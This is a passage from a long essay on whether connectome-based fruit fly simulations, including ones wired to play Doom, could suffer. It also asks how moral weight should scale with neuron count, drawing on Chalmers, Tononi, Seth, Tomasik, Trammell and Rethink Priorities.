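In an earlier set of bumblebee experiments, an unexpected drop of sugar made bees more willing to try an ambiguous option. Researchers had interpreted this as something like optimism, but the critique *Do Insects Have Emotions?* argues that the sugar may simply have made the bees more eager to feed. The same objection applies to the hot feeders, since a bee could put a negative value on heat and a positive value on sugar, add them up and act on the result without feeling anything.

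The biologist Shelley Adamo argues that engineers can build a robot that avoids damage, learns from it and trades it off against other goals, all without feelings. A decapitated fruit fly will still clean a bristle that someone touches, so aimed grooming doesn't require a brain. Sceptics also cite older observations that C. H. Eisemann and colleagues collected in 1984. Insects with a crushed foot walked on it with normal force, and a locust kept feeding while a mantis ate it.

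The locust's behaviour doesn't rule out insect pain. Soldiers and athletes sometimes feel little from serious injuries until later, and an insect may feel heat but not damage to its abdomen. Adamo's point is harder to answer, because it applies to every behavioural test. The usual response is that insects, unlike machines built to pass tests, are distant relatives of animals that do feel pain, and their neurons work in much the same way, so the simplest explanation of similar behaviour may be a similar inner cause. This argument has some force for a real fly but is weaker for a simulated one, which has no ancestors and whose programmer may well have built it to behave like a fly.

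In his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch suggests a way to act without settling the dispute. He calls an animal a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and enough is known to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. He counts insects as candidates. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which dozens of researchers signed in 2024, similarly says there is at least a realistic possibility that insects have conscious experience. Neither the book nor the declaration claims that insects are probably sentient.

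Those who favour precaution can point to past mistakes. Weir writes in *What It's Like To Be A Worm* that until the 1980s surgeons commonly operated on newborn babies without anaesthesia, partly because they assumed babies felt no meaningful pain.

### Would the right program be enough?

If living flies suffer, whether a simulated fly would also suffer depends on what produces suffering in a fly. Computationalism is the view that running the right computation is enough for a mind, whatever the hardware. Bostrom assumed this when he estimated the computing power needed to simulate human history. Eon Systems, the company behind the simulated fly of March 2026, assumes it too. According to Gizmodo's *Could This AI Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading?*, the company believes that a perfect digital copy of a person's neural activity would be conscious.

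The philosopher David Chalmers set out the best-known argument for the view in his 1995 paper *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Suppose surgeons replace one neuron in a woman's brain with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. Nothing else in her brain changes, so she behaves as before. They then replace the other neurons one by one until her whole brain is made of chips, and she still says that her toothache hurts.

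If the chips cannot support experience, then she lost hers at some point. She may have lost it all at once, but it is hard to believe that a single neuron made the difference between a full inner life and none. Or her experience may have faded gradually. At some stage, her toothache would then have been only a faint trace of what it had been, yet she would have sincerely described it as agonising. She would have been rational and attentive but wrong about nearly everything she felt. Chalmers finds this implausible as well, though he doesn't claim it is logically impossible, and he concludes that her experience would have survived. He extends this conclusion to software that reproduces the organisation of her brain.

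The argument is weaker for a fly. It persuades largely because it would be strange for a thinking person to be badly mistaken about her own pain. A fly makes no reports about its experience and may have no beliefs about it, so its feelings could fade during the replacement without the fly being mistaken about anything. A computationalist can reply that if chips can support a person's pain, silicon is no barrier to pain in general, and one would need a special reason to think it is a barrier in flies.

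A second limit matters more for current models. Chalmers's argument covers only chips that do everything the neurons did, as far as the rest of the brain can tell. Existing fly models use one short equation for each neuron and reproduce far less of what it does, so a computationalist can reject them as candidates for sentience without giving up any of the theory.

### Why the hardware might matter

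The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi denies that running any program is enough to make a computer conscious. According to his integrated information theory, the amount of consciousness in a physical system, which he calls Φ (phi), depends on how strongly its parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. In a brain, each neuron physically acts on thousands of others, and many of them act back. In an ordinary computer, a transistor affects only a few others at each tick of a clock, and the same circuits simulate one neuron after another. The computer has this physical structure whatever it simulates, so the theory implies that it would have almost no consciousness even if it simulated a brain perfectly.

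In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Graham Findlay and colleagues designed a small computer that exactly reproduced the behaviour of a network of four simple units. By the theory's measure, the network was a single integrated whole, while the computer broke up into many fragments, each with only a trace of Φ. If the theory is correct, whether a simulated fly can suffer depends partly on which machine runs it. Hardware in which each artificial neuron was a separate physical part, wired to the others as in a fly, might be conscious. The chip that Ye used for his fly probably would not be, since it keeps the states of its neurons in memory and updates them with shared circuits.

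In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a simple grid of logic gates, doing nothing anyone would call intelligent, could have more Φ, the theory's measure of consciousness, than a human brain. Tononi accepted this and said that such a grid would be conscious. Most critics see this as a reason to reject the theory. Its supporters can reply that intuitions about grids are poor evidence, and that computationalism has strange implications too. In principle, a large enough group of clerks with pencils could carry out the same computation as the brain of a fly in pain. A computationalist has to either accept that the clerks would create a pain that none of them feels or explain why clerks are different from chips.

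On biological views, the difference is life itself. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), argues that the brain's most basic task is to keep a body alive, and that feelings are closely connected to how it predicts and regulates the body's condition. A starving fly will die if it doesn't find food, but a program can keep running indefinitely with its hunger variable at its maximum. Seth also doubts that chips could gradually replace neurons as Chalmers describes, because a neuron's signalling is hard to separate from its metabolism, and a chip that reproduced both might have to be close to a living cell.

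People often summarize the biological case by saying that a simulated storm gets nobody wet. Geekweek's *Cyfrowy klon muchy trafił do gier. Internauci tworzą szalone projekty*, a Polish report on the fly simulations, cites unnamed experts who compare them to a model of a hurricane that does no damage inside the computer. The comparison doesn't settle much, because a simulated calculator really does add. Adding only requires getting from the right inputs to the right outputs, and computationalists and their opponents disagree about whether pain is more like adding or more like rain. Seth's version is stronger because it gives a reason, which is that feelings serve the survival of a living body. A computationalist will then ask which features of life matter. If the answer is the regulation of energy and damage, a programmer could add a simulated body that regulates both. If the answer is the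 chemistry itself, it is hard to see why chemistry should feel like anything, although it is just as hard to see why computation should.

### The flies that played Doom

In September 2026 many people saw a simulated insect apparently being punished. The MaleCNS connectome was free to download, and three days after its publication on 3 September, a software engineer, Alex Wormuth, announced that he was training a simulated fly to play Doom, a shooting game from 1993. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) quotes his description, in which each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, the network's activity controls the game, and damage triggers "a stimulus to two PPL101 dopamine cells as reinforcement".

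Others soon connected the network to Super Mario 64, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. One programmer gave a simulated fly a fear of approaching fly swatters by making a growing dark shape trigger an escape response. Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* describes a second project by Wormuth, who gave a fly network $100 to trade bitcoin. Profits activated 15 reward neurons, and losses activated two neurons associated with unpleasant stimuli. After a day, the network had gained a dollar.

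In the Doom project, the program converts the picture's brightness into input for 3,335 of the fly's light-sensing neurons and its colours into input for another 811, according to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026). The activity spreads through the network, and the program turns some of it into moves, turns and shots. When an enemy hits the player, the two dopamine neurons receive an artificial pulse. PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* adds that the pulse changes the strength of nearly 4,200 connections leading to a neuron called MBON11, so this model, unlike those with fixed weights, can change a few of its connections.

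The choice of neurons follows real biology. In a living fly, the two PPL101 cells reach into the mushroom body, a region that stores memories of smells. If they are active while the fly smells something, they weaken the connections by which that smell excites MBON11. Since activity in MBON11 encourages the fly to approach, the fly afterwards tends to avoid the smell. Experimenters can produce this avoidance without a shock by activating these dopamine cells with light. In the simulation, the pulse is supposed to produce the same avoidance of whatever was on the screen when the player took damage.

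Calling this punishment overstates what the mechanism does. The pulse adjusts about one in 6,000 of the 25.6 million connections Ye counted in a model built from the same map. The program doesn't simulate an injury, and the pulse doesn't involve any of the fly's nociceptors. Apart from the adjusted connections, it leaves no lasting state comparable to the heightened sensitivity of an injured fly.

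Wormuth chose what triggers the pulse, which weakens the case that it causes pain. He could have linked it to picking up ammunition instead, and the network's activity after each pulse would be the same. But this can't be the whole case against pain, because an experimenter using light can also choose what triggers a pulse in a living fly. The case depends on what the pulse does inside the animal or the model. Even in living flies, a pulse may teach without feeling bad. *Investigating innate valence signals in Drosophila (2025)* describes tests of whether flies sought or avoided the activation of their dopamine neurons by light, using more than 50 genetically altered lines, each with different neurons that light could activate. Related work suggests that one small group of dopamine neurons, including some from the cluster to which PPL101 belongs, can drive approach under some conditions and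 avoidance under others, so a pulse in these cells is an uncertain sign of displeasure even in a fly.

There is also no sign that the pulse works. According to PlayGround.ru, Wormuth himself warned that nothing yet shows the model learning to survive longer, and that an earlier version failed tests of simple conditioning. Infobae reports that the character still couldn't survive after thousands of rounds, whereas a living fly learns about a shock in one trial. Some press accounts also describe rewards, though Wormuth's announcement mentions only damage. Leong (2026) writes in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* that the system rewards survival, and Geekweek writes that it rewards kills. Geekweek also quotes Wormuth as saying that the fly had killed one enemy and probably didn't understand that this was the aim.

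The model meets the anatomical criteria among Birch's eight almost automatically, because copying a fly's wiring also copies the regions that combine information and the sensory pathways into them. An unused copy of the wiring map on a disk would meet those criteria equally well. The model does badly on the others, since it has no chemistry for a painkiller to act on and no wound to tend, and it has failed at learning. Birch's team designed the criteria for animals, whose anatomy and behaviour come with a living body, and a high score would mean less for a program whose designer had read the list.

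### Mineault's reassurance and Webb's unease

The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault responded to the craze in a blog post, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). He says that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains are not conscious. Of the demonstrations whose code he could find, most do not use the fly's own circuits all the way from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber player was trained so heavily on one piece of music that it hardly uses its eyes and fails on other pieces. He considers the connectome irrelevant in projects that put a flexible trained controller on top of it, or that adjust it by training until it produces the desired behaviour. He also notes that the connectome leaves out a lot about the brain.

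A preprint from earlier in 2026 supports a similar point. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that researchers trained a network based on a roundworm's connectome to move a simulated fly body. If a network with a worm's wiring can be trained to make a fly's body walk, lifelike walking is no evidence that the network works like a fly's brain.

This removes the most tempting reason to think that the flies suffer, which is that they appear to act like animals. The network itself might still feel something that never shows up in the game. Whether it could depends on which processes matter for feeling, and so the model's omissions become more important. For a computationalist, the answer depends on whether the missing parts belong to the computation that produces pain. On Seth's view or Tononi's, the omissions hardly matter, because even a complete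 model on the same computer would feel nothing or almost nothing. Supporters of all three views can therefore agree that the Doom fly is very unlikely to suffer, though they would disagree about a much better simulation.

The technology writer Matt Webb also thinks the connectome is unlikely to be sentient, but in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (2026) he says the experiments left him with "a nagging feeling of wrongness". He thinks sentience comes in degrees, with ants only just above rocks, and gives two reasons for treating the connectome with some respect. The first is that it comes from something that was alive, and he suspects the pattern of the neurons captures part of what made the fly what it was. The second is that a future sentient AI could start from a small, ready-made nervous system, an idea he offers very speculatively, so the connectome might be an early ancestor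 of such an AI.

Webb worries most that people who get used to treating a fly's connectome as a toy may find it hard to stop when the connectome comes from a cat or a human baby. He asks for small rituals of gratitude but doesn't want the hobbyists to stop, and he points out that scientists have bred and killed countless fruit flies for research. Qubit reports that someone felt sorry enough for the simulated flies to build them a heaven with flowering meadows and endless fruit trees.

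His argument gives a reason to behave decently towards simulations in general, whatever the probability that the fly suffers. But because it doesn't depend on that probability, it can't help someone decide whether a million simulated flies matter more than one injured mouse.

### Putting a number on it

For that decision one needs p, the probability that a given simulated insect is sentient. A person can build it up as a product:

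p = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

A is the claim that living fruit flies are sentient. B is the claim that a program running on an ordinary computer could be sentient the way flies are. C is the claim that the particular model includes whatever makes flies sentient. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any survey or study. They represent the judgments of three imaginary people about a point-neuron fly simulation like those of 2026.

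| | Sceptic | Undecided | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: living flies are sentient | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| B: a program could be, if flies are | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| C: this model is good enough, if A and B hold | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| p | 0.00000025 | 0.0012 | 0.072 |

The generous person's answer is almost 300,000 times the sceptic's, though neither holds an absurd view on any single line. In a calculation of total suffering, that gap could easily matter more than everything known about how many flies a computer can simulate.

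Each factor is estimated "given" that the earlier claims are true, and this can change the estimate. Someone who believes that flies are sentient because of Barron and Klein's argument already thinks that a certain function produces experience, so she should be fairly open to B. Someone who believes it because flies are living bodies that struggle to stay alive might put A at 0.8 and B at 0.02. If she multiplied her 0.8 by a computationalist friend's 0.9 for B, she would get a number that neither of them believes.

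Adding steps can also mislead if their probabilities are multiplied as though the steps were unrelated. For example, a person might object that the model lacks hormones, glia, a body and true synaptic strengths, give each gap a 0.3 chance of being harmless, and multiply to get 0.0081. But if feeling depends only on the broad pattern of signals, probably none of the gaps matters, so the chance that all four are harmless is much higher than 0.0081. A full estimate would also add the chance that a program is sentient although living flies are not, but this is presumably tiny for a copy of a fly.

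A better model raises C but doesn't change the other two factors. Suppose an emulation reproduced a fly's chemistry, learning and body so well that the undecided person raised C from 0.01 to 0.6. Her p would rise sixtyfold, to 0.072. More detail could never raise it above 0.12, the product of her first two numbers.

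## Does a larger brain count for more than a small one?

Two people could agree on the probability that a simulated fly is sentient but disagree about its moral weight, which is how much its suffering would matter (the factor w in the total). One might hold that a fly in agony matters as much as a human in agony, and the other that it matters half a million times less, because a human has about half a million times as many neurons. Anatomists can count neurons, but no experiment shows how to convert a neuron count into a moral weight. People mostly argue from thought experiments and from the little that neuroscientists know about how brains produce pain.

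### From neurons to moral weight

Most proposals are versions of one formula. With a human's weight set at 1, an animal with n neurons has the weight

w = (n / 86 billion)^a

where a is the scaling exponent. If a is 0, every animal weighs the same. If a is 1, the rule is linear, and weight is proportional to the number of neurons. An exponent between 0 and 1 gives small brains more weight per neuron than large ones, and an exponent above 1 gives them less. A threshold rule works differently, with full weight for every brain above a certain size and none for the rest.

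By Ye's count of 166,700 neurons in a fly's brain and nerve cord, a human has about 516,000 times as many neurons as a fly. The rules turn that ratio into very different weights:

| Rule | Exponent | Flies equal to one human | A million flies, in humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Square root | 0.5 | 718 | 1,400 |
| Linear | 1 | 516,000 | 1.9 |
| Faster than linear | 1.5 | 370 million | 0.003 |
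| Threshold that flies pass | none | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Threshold that flies fail | none | no number is enough | 0 |

The last two columns assume that flies meet any threshold for sentience, and that the fly and the human are suffering at the same fraction of the worst each can experience. The example of a million flies in the first section gave each fly a weight of 0.001, which corresponds to an exponent just above 0.5.

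The philosopher William MacAskill has endorsed two very different rules. In 2015 someone asked him whether he would rather save one horse-sized duck or a hundred duck-sized horses. He chose the horses and said his best guess was to use the logarithm of neural mass, an answer that the researcher Carl Shulman took as a foil on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2015). Applied to neuron counts, a logarithm makes one human equal to about two flies. (Applied to mass, the answer depends on the unit, since a brain lighter than one gram gets a negative weight if one measures in grams.)

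In his later book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill suggested linear weighting as a rough guide. Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals* reports his conclusion that humans outweigh all farmed animals, including fish, by thirty to one, though wild fish have more neurons in total than humans do. A supplement to the book, *Vertebrate neuron counts* (2023), more cautiously describes neuron count as a plausible proxy for moral status, because it probably correlates with cognitive capacity, but an imperfect one. The supplement covers only vertebrates. Switching from a logarithmic to a linear rule raises the number of flies equal to one human from two to half a million.

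### Arguments for counting size

On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik retells an argument by Robert Wiblin that compares a mouse with a "Mouse+", whose brain contains everything in the mouse's brain plus extra machinery, so that it can do all that the mouse can and more. The extra machinery should perhaps count for something. This is hard to dispute, but it supports only the weak conclusion that a larger brain doesn't count for less. If the machinery just gives Mouse+ a better sense of direction, its pain may be no worse than the mouse's.

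The philosopher Peter Vallentyne argued that humans presumably have a much greater capacity for pain and pleasure than mice because they have more of the relevant neurons, neurotransmitters and receptors. Tomasik adds that humans have about a thousand times as many neurons as rodents, and that their "hedonic hotspots", brain regions that help generate pleasure, are also about a thousand times larger (roughly a cubic centimetre, compared with a cubic millimetre in rodents).

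However, feelings may not shrink along with the brain. In *The Moral Importance of Invertebrates Such as Insects*, Knutsson (2015) points out that if pain evolved to keep animals away from harm, a very faint pain might not motivate a small animal enough, though he doesn't regard this as decisive. Tomasik (2009) makes a related point in *Sentience and brain size*, drawing on the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. If strong emotion uses energy, animals should evolve no more of it than they need, and it is unclear why a large animal would need far more intense feelings than a small one to eat, mate and avoid predators.

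A larger brain might count for more because a cleverer animal has more options and may need more levels of pleasure and pain to choose among them. Those extra levels could fit within the same range, just as marking a ruler in millimetres instead of centimetres doesn't make it longer, or they could extend the range to stronger extremes. The philosopher Adam Shriver, in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*, credits Henry Shevlin with this distinction and knows of no particular reason to expect stronger extremes.

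Shulman's more ambitious argument supports a rule at least close to linear. Suppose a large mind can divide into many smaller minds, each conscious, and then rejoin without gaining or losing a neuron. He guesses that the joined mind has at least roughly the same moral weight as all the separate ones together. If it had the weight of only one small mind, joining a thousand suffering minds would remove 99.9% of the suffering, even though nobody had treated the cause of the pain.

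Tomasik is willing to accept that kind of result because there is "no law of conservation of consciousness" like the one for energy. He imagines a surgeon who moves half of someone's brain into another body and helps both halves adapt, leaving two people. Each would have a vote, and most people would agree that the two together deserve more concern than the original person did. So dividing a brain can plausibly add moral weight without adding neurons. How much it adds probably depends on how completely each half recovers what the whole could do. Shulman's argument leaves the same question open, since it yields a linear rule for real animals only if a large brain resembles a collection of small ones.

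### The case for equal weight

Tomasik compares a man with a snail to explain why a small brain's pain might matter as much as a large one's. Harry is exercising to music when his knee starts to hurt. His brain receives 500 pain signals and 500 signals of enjoyment. A minute later the pain signals have dropped to 50, and he decides the knee doesn't really hurt any more. Sam the snail is crawling towards a possible mate, with five signals of enjoyment, when an experimenter gives him a shock that produces 50 pain signals. He recoils at once. Harry barely notices 50 pain signals, but for Sam the same number may be among the worst pain he has felt in a long time.

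Shulman replied that if all of Harry's pleasures and pains became ten times weaker, Harry could still make much the same choices, losing only some of the finer gradations. Yet he could remember his earlier feelings as stronger, so intensity seems to be more than the ratio between signals. Tomasik answered that Sam would also remember stronger feelings if his weakened by the same factor. Memory lets each animal compare its present feelings with its own past ones, but not with the other animal's.

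An evolutionary argument supports the same conclusion as the story of the snail. Shriver reports the philosopher Tatjana Višak's suggestion that feelings represent how good or bad a situation is for an animal's fitness compared with its other options. If beetles and humans both represent their worst possible situation with the worst feeling they have, and those feelings don't differ dramatically in some other way, the beetle's feeling matters as much as the human's.

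Measuring pain only against an animal's own range leads to problems when the same method is applied to very simple systems. Computer processors contain a circuit called a branch predictor, which guesses which way a program will go at its next branch. It can only be right or wrong, so a wrong guess is the worst outcome it can have. On a strict version of the equal-weight view, each wrong guess would be as bad as a zebra being killed by a lion, which Tomasik finds absurd.

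A threshold would exclude the branch predictor, but it also creates odd cases. With a threshold of 160,000 neurons, a fly would count as much as a human, but would stop counting if it lost 5% of its neurons. Someone who believed in a threshold but was unsure where it lay would in effect give gradually more weight to larger brains, because they are more likely to pass it.

Supporters of equality also point out that nobody weights humans by brain size. Tomasik wrote in 2009 that men have about four billion more brain cells than women on average, yet no one concludes that men's pain matters more. A defender of size weighting can reply that such differences are tiny compared with those between species, and that treating all humans as equals prevents a lot of harm. These are reasons to treat humans equally in practice, but a small difference in neurons could still make a small difference in moral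 weight.

### Why small brains might get more weight per neuron

Tomasik is undecided between the two camps but rejects the pure version of each. He argues that bees evolved to get by with small brains and little energy, so their brains are probably more efficient than human ones. He compares them to the software in a hearing aid, which does its job on a far smaller machine than a supercomputer. The human brain also devotes many neurons to things that bees don't do, so a smaller share of it may be involved in pain.

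Some data on behaviour are consistent with this. Tomasik quotes counts of distinct behaviours for several animals: 59 for honeybee workers, 22 for North American moose, 44 for De Brazza's monkeys and 123 for bottlenose dolphins. The exact figures mean little because biologists have to decide what counts as one behaviour, but a moose clearly doesn't have hundreds of times as many behaviours as a bee. The number of behaviours an animal has may not be related to its capacity to suffer, though.

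As a rough rule, Tomasik suggests that a brain's moral weight grows with its number of neurons raised to the power of 2/5. By this rule, one human would count as much as about 190 flies. He derives the exponent from his intuition that a human matters at most 10^2 times as much as a cockroach, despite having about 10^5 times as many neurons, so the exponent can't independently support that intuition.

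He also shows that the exponent may depend on what is being compared. Suppose a human brain consists of a million parts, each the size of an insect's brain, and a tenth of them, or 100,000, are in some state like suffering at any moment. If a punch in the face raises the number to 200,000, it adds 100,000 suffering parts rather than a million. Since 100,000 is a million to the power 5/6, the exponent for a single injury is 5/6. But the exponent is 1 when comparing ten ordinary minutes of the human's life with ten minutes of an insect's. If the insect also suffers a tenth of the time, the human brain contains a million times as much suffering over those ten minutes.

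Tomasik calls these numbers contrived, and he cares more about a real insect than about a part of a human brain with as many neurons. Still, the distinction matters for simulations, because the choice to run one at all concerns a whole life, and his example gives a higher exponent for a whole life than for one more injury.

### Where a square root could come from

One argument for weighting brains by the square root of their size starts with an animal whose brain is copied N times, with all the copies connected to the same eyes and muscles. At first the animal has N times as much feeling, assuming each copy has its own. It also overreacts to everything, because its muscles receive N times the usual signal. Evolution would have to bring its behaviour back to normal, either by weakening the feelings that a given event causes or by weakening the response that a given amount of feeling causes.

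The animal would have as much feeling as it had with one brain if only the feelings changed, and N times as much if only the responses changed. A symmetrical guess is that the feelings and responses each shrink by a factor of √N, which leaves √N times the original feeling.

The result depends entirely on the symmetry, which depends on how one divides the path from stimulus to response. Pain, for example, could have three adjustable stages: how strongly the animal senses a burn, how unpleasant the sensation is, and how strongly the animal reacts. If evolution spread the reduction evenly over them, the first two would reduce the unpleasantness, the exponent would be 1/3, and one human would equal about 80 flies. With one stage before the feeling and two after it, the exponent would be 2/3, and one human would equal about 6,400 flies.

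The argument also requires a large brain to be a bundle of copies of a smaller one. Instead, one copy could have kept doing the old job while the others evolved new uses that involve no extra feeling. The square root is a convenient middle value for someone who has no idea whether size matters fully or not at all, but it probably has no stronger justification.

### Counting interactions

Other exponents follow from assumptions about which parts of the brain produce feeling. If many small units each independently contribute a little, doubling the number of units doubles the total, which gives an exponent of 1. Suppose instead that feeling comes from interactions between two kinds of unit, and that every unit of one kind interacts with every unit of the other. Doubling the brain then doubles the number of units of each kind and quadruples the interactions, which gives an exponent of 2. With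 three kinds of unit acting together, the exponent would be 3.

A real neuron can't interact with all the others. Tomasik cites an average of about 7,000 connections per neuron in humans, and notes that a network in which everything connected equally to everything else would carry little information. If the number of interactions per neuron stays the same as the brain grows, the exponent returns to 1. If it grows somewhat, the exponent is between 1 and 2. The first fly model had 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and a human brain has around 10^15 synapses. Counting by synapses, one human equals 20 million flies, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.25 in the number of neurons. This estimate assumes that suffering increases with the number of synapses, which nobody has shown.

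### A larger field of experience

The economist Philip Trammell (2024), in *Experience size*, argues that people who compare animals' feelings usually ask how intense the feelings are and overlook the size of the whole experience. His model for size is the visual field. Someone who regains sight in a blind eye sees everything she saw before and more, and the old part of the scene doesn't shrink. Trammell thinks everything one feels at a moment has a size in the same sense. Two aching arms are worse than one, even if neither hurts more than the single arm did. Similarly, a fly's pain could be as intense as a human's in every part of its experience and still be less pain in total.

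Trammell tested this idea with the philosopher Bob Fischer, who led a large project on comparing animal welfare. They considered patients whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. Both were willing to say that such a patient has two streams of experience, each feeling one side of the body. They disagreed about how bad pain throughout the body would be for the patient, compared with someone whose brain was intact. They discussed burning alive, but Trammell writes about an ice bath and assumes that Fischer would judge it in the same way. On that assumption, Fischer's view implies that the bath would be about 1.98 times as bad for the patient, because each half keeps roughly 99% of the whole brain's capacity for welfare. Trammell guesses 0.99 times, because each half feels only half as much cold.

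Trammell also finds it suspicious that taking a brain apart could keep adding value. If a surgeon rebuilt a human brain as several monkey brains, then as many mouse brains, then as thousands of insect brains, an exponent below 1 on neuron count would make the total moral weight rise at each step. Separating the insect brains into loose neurons would then reduce the total to zero. He thinks it more natural for weight to grow faster than the number of neurons. But if feeling needs some minimum organisation, we would expect a sudden drop at the end, just as a book loses most of its meaning only when someone cuts the sentences into letters. Trammell concedes that people's preference for large animals may be a bias towards minds like their own. He adds that a faster-than-linear rule would allow slightly larger artificial minds to outweigh humans by a lot, which he doesn't expect many people to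 find intuitive.

Michael St. Jules, who worked with Fischer, objected that the unpleasantness of pain may not spread over a field. A burn has a location, but the brain seems to use some of the same structures for the unpleasantness of burns, of social rejection and of watching someone else get hurt, and rejection isn't felt anywhere in particular. If he is right, a larger body map adds detail to a pain without making it more unpleasant. Trammell replied that people often feel pain in one hand and not the other, and that calling this an illusion requires strong evidence.

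Even if Trammell is right, it isn't clear how to measure the size of an experience across species. If we measured it by field of view, a fly would have a larger experience than a human, because its eyes take in more of its surroundings. We could obviously use neuron count instead, but that measure would have all the problems of counting neurons.

### What Rethink Priorities made of neuron counts

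Shriver wrote his report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, as part of the project that Fischer led. He accepts that using neuron counts is better than ignoring animals altogether, and that every ability relevant to welfare needs some minimum number of neurons. But he objects to using the count as the only measure.

Part of Shriver's argument is a thought experiment about a very small network, in which a chain of five additional neurons replaces one direct connection between two neurons. Each neuron in the chain fires whenever the previous one does, so the network has 62.5% more neurons but still produces the same output for every input. If weight were proportional to neuron count, the network's capacity for suffering would have risen by 62.5% with no observable difference. Real brains tend to prune useless neurons, as Shriver admits, so in animals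 more neurons usually mean more processing.

He also reviews brain-scan studies of pain. Some link greater sensitivity to pain with thicker cortex in certain regions, but chronic pain more often goes along with a loss of volume in regions associated with pain. In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues trained a program to recognise from a scan, with more than 90% accuracy, whether a person was in acute physical pain. The program had to look for reduced activity in some places as well as increased activity in others. Researchers also can't tell from the amount of activity that one person is in more pain than another. This is good evidence against the simple idea that more active neurons mean more pain. It is weaker evidence about how flies compare with humans, because the number of neurons varies far less among people than between species.

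Another argument for neuron counts is that they match people's intuitions about the moral value of animals. Slate Star Codex's *Cortical Neuron Number Matches Intuitive Perceptions Of Moral Value Across Animals* (2019) compared survey answers with counts of neurons in the cortex (or its nearest equivalent). Respondents thought that about 50 cows had the moral value of one human, and 53 cows have as many cortical neurons as one human. The match failed for lobsters, which are the animals in the survey most like insects and so the most relevant here. Respondents equated 4,000 lobsters with one human, while the neuron count gives 160,000. The blog has since marked the post as partially retracted. Shriver adds that cuteness would also rank chimpanzees above pigs and pigs above chickens, and nobody would accept it as a measure of moral weight.

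In Shriver's example, the choice between helping ten humans and helping 5,000 chickens by two points each depends on how many more neurons a human has than a chicken, which is about 390 times as many. Shriver calculates the chickens' total gain as 12.82 human points and prefers to help the humans, who gain 20. But the chickens' total should be 5,000 × 2 × 0.002564, or 25.64, which favours helping them instead.

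Shriver recommends using the count as one of several factors. Fischer's team mainly used a different method to estimate welfare ranges. They assumed that welfare consists of pleasant and unpleasant experience, listed some 90 traits that might bear on it, and searched the literature for evidence of each trait in 11 farmed species. The more traits a species seemed to have, the wider its estimated range. They combined several ways of scoring the traits and multiplied the result by the probability that the species is sentient.

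In early 2023, Rethink Priorities published estimates of how much animals count relative to a human, who counts as 1. Its middle estimates were 0.33 for chickens, 0.07 for bees, 0.013 for black soldier flies and 0.002 for silkworms. The estimates were very uncertain, and the range for black soldier flies ran from 0 to about 0.2. If a fruit fly had the same weight as a black soldier fly, one human would equal 77 fruit flies, which corresponds to weight rising with neuron count to the power of about a third.

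These figures already include the probability that the living animal is sentient, so anyone who enters them as w and then multiplies by p counts the same doubt twice. To estimate w for a simulated insect, one has to remove that probability first.

Trammell's main criticism is that a list of traits leaves out the size of an experience. Fruit flies show what look like symptoms of depression, so they count as having that trait, but he suspects that a fly's depression is a smaller experience and so can't be as bad. Fischer's team could answer that they know of no evidence that unpleasant experiences differ in size. A list also depends on how thoroughly biologists have studied each species. Beetles, for example, did badly in the review of insect pain because of a lack of experiments. The method also assumes that each trait widens an animal's welfare range, but an animal could lack most human emotions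 and still feel burns as intensely as a human does.

### Averaging over the rules

Many exponents are defensible, and averaging the weights they imply favours insects, as Tomasik pointed out in 2009. If there is a 20% chance that an insect suffers at least half as much as a human, its expected weight is at least 0.1, even if 0.001 seems the most likely value.

The result depends on the choice of unit. Suppose someone assigns a 50% chance to the equal-weight rule and a 50% chance to the linear rule. If a human is set at 1, a fly is worth either 1 or almost nothing, so its expected weight is about 0.5 and two flies equal one human. If a fly is set at 1 instead, the same beliefs make a human worth either 1 or 516,000, so a human's expected weight is about 258,000 flies. Philosophers call this the two-envelopes problem, after a puzzle about money.

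Escaping this problem requires something whose value stays fixed whichever rule is true. Human pain is a natural candidate because people know it at first hand, and holding it fixed gives the fly's pain more weight. But someone who thinks each neuron makes a fixed contribution could just as well hold the fly's pain constant and conclude that human pain is far worse than anyone had assumed.

### Many subjects in one head

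A large brain could also matter more if it contains more than one conscious subject. In *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules examine the hypothesis that some parts of a brain have conscious experiences that the person never notices and can't report. Human brains have room for more such parts than insect brains, so the hypothesis would raise the moral weight of humans. It can do so even if it is improbable, because a 1% chance that a human brain contains 516,000 fly-sized subjects makes the expected number more than 5,000.

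Fischer and colleagues advise against acting on the hypothesis for now. On standard functionalist theories, a state is conscious because of how it relates to the senses, to other mental states and to behaviour, and few groups of neurons inside a brain have the right relations. A cluster of 166,700 neurons in the visual cortex has no body to protect and never has to decide whether to flee. The brain also seems to have only one or a few systems for some of the functions that feeling may need, such as selective attention. Shriver adds that one can also invent improbable hypotheses with large consequences in the other direction, and it isn't obvious why only this one should count.

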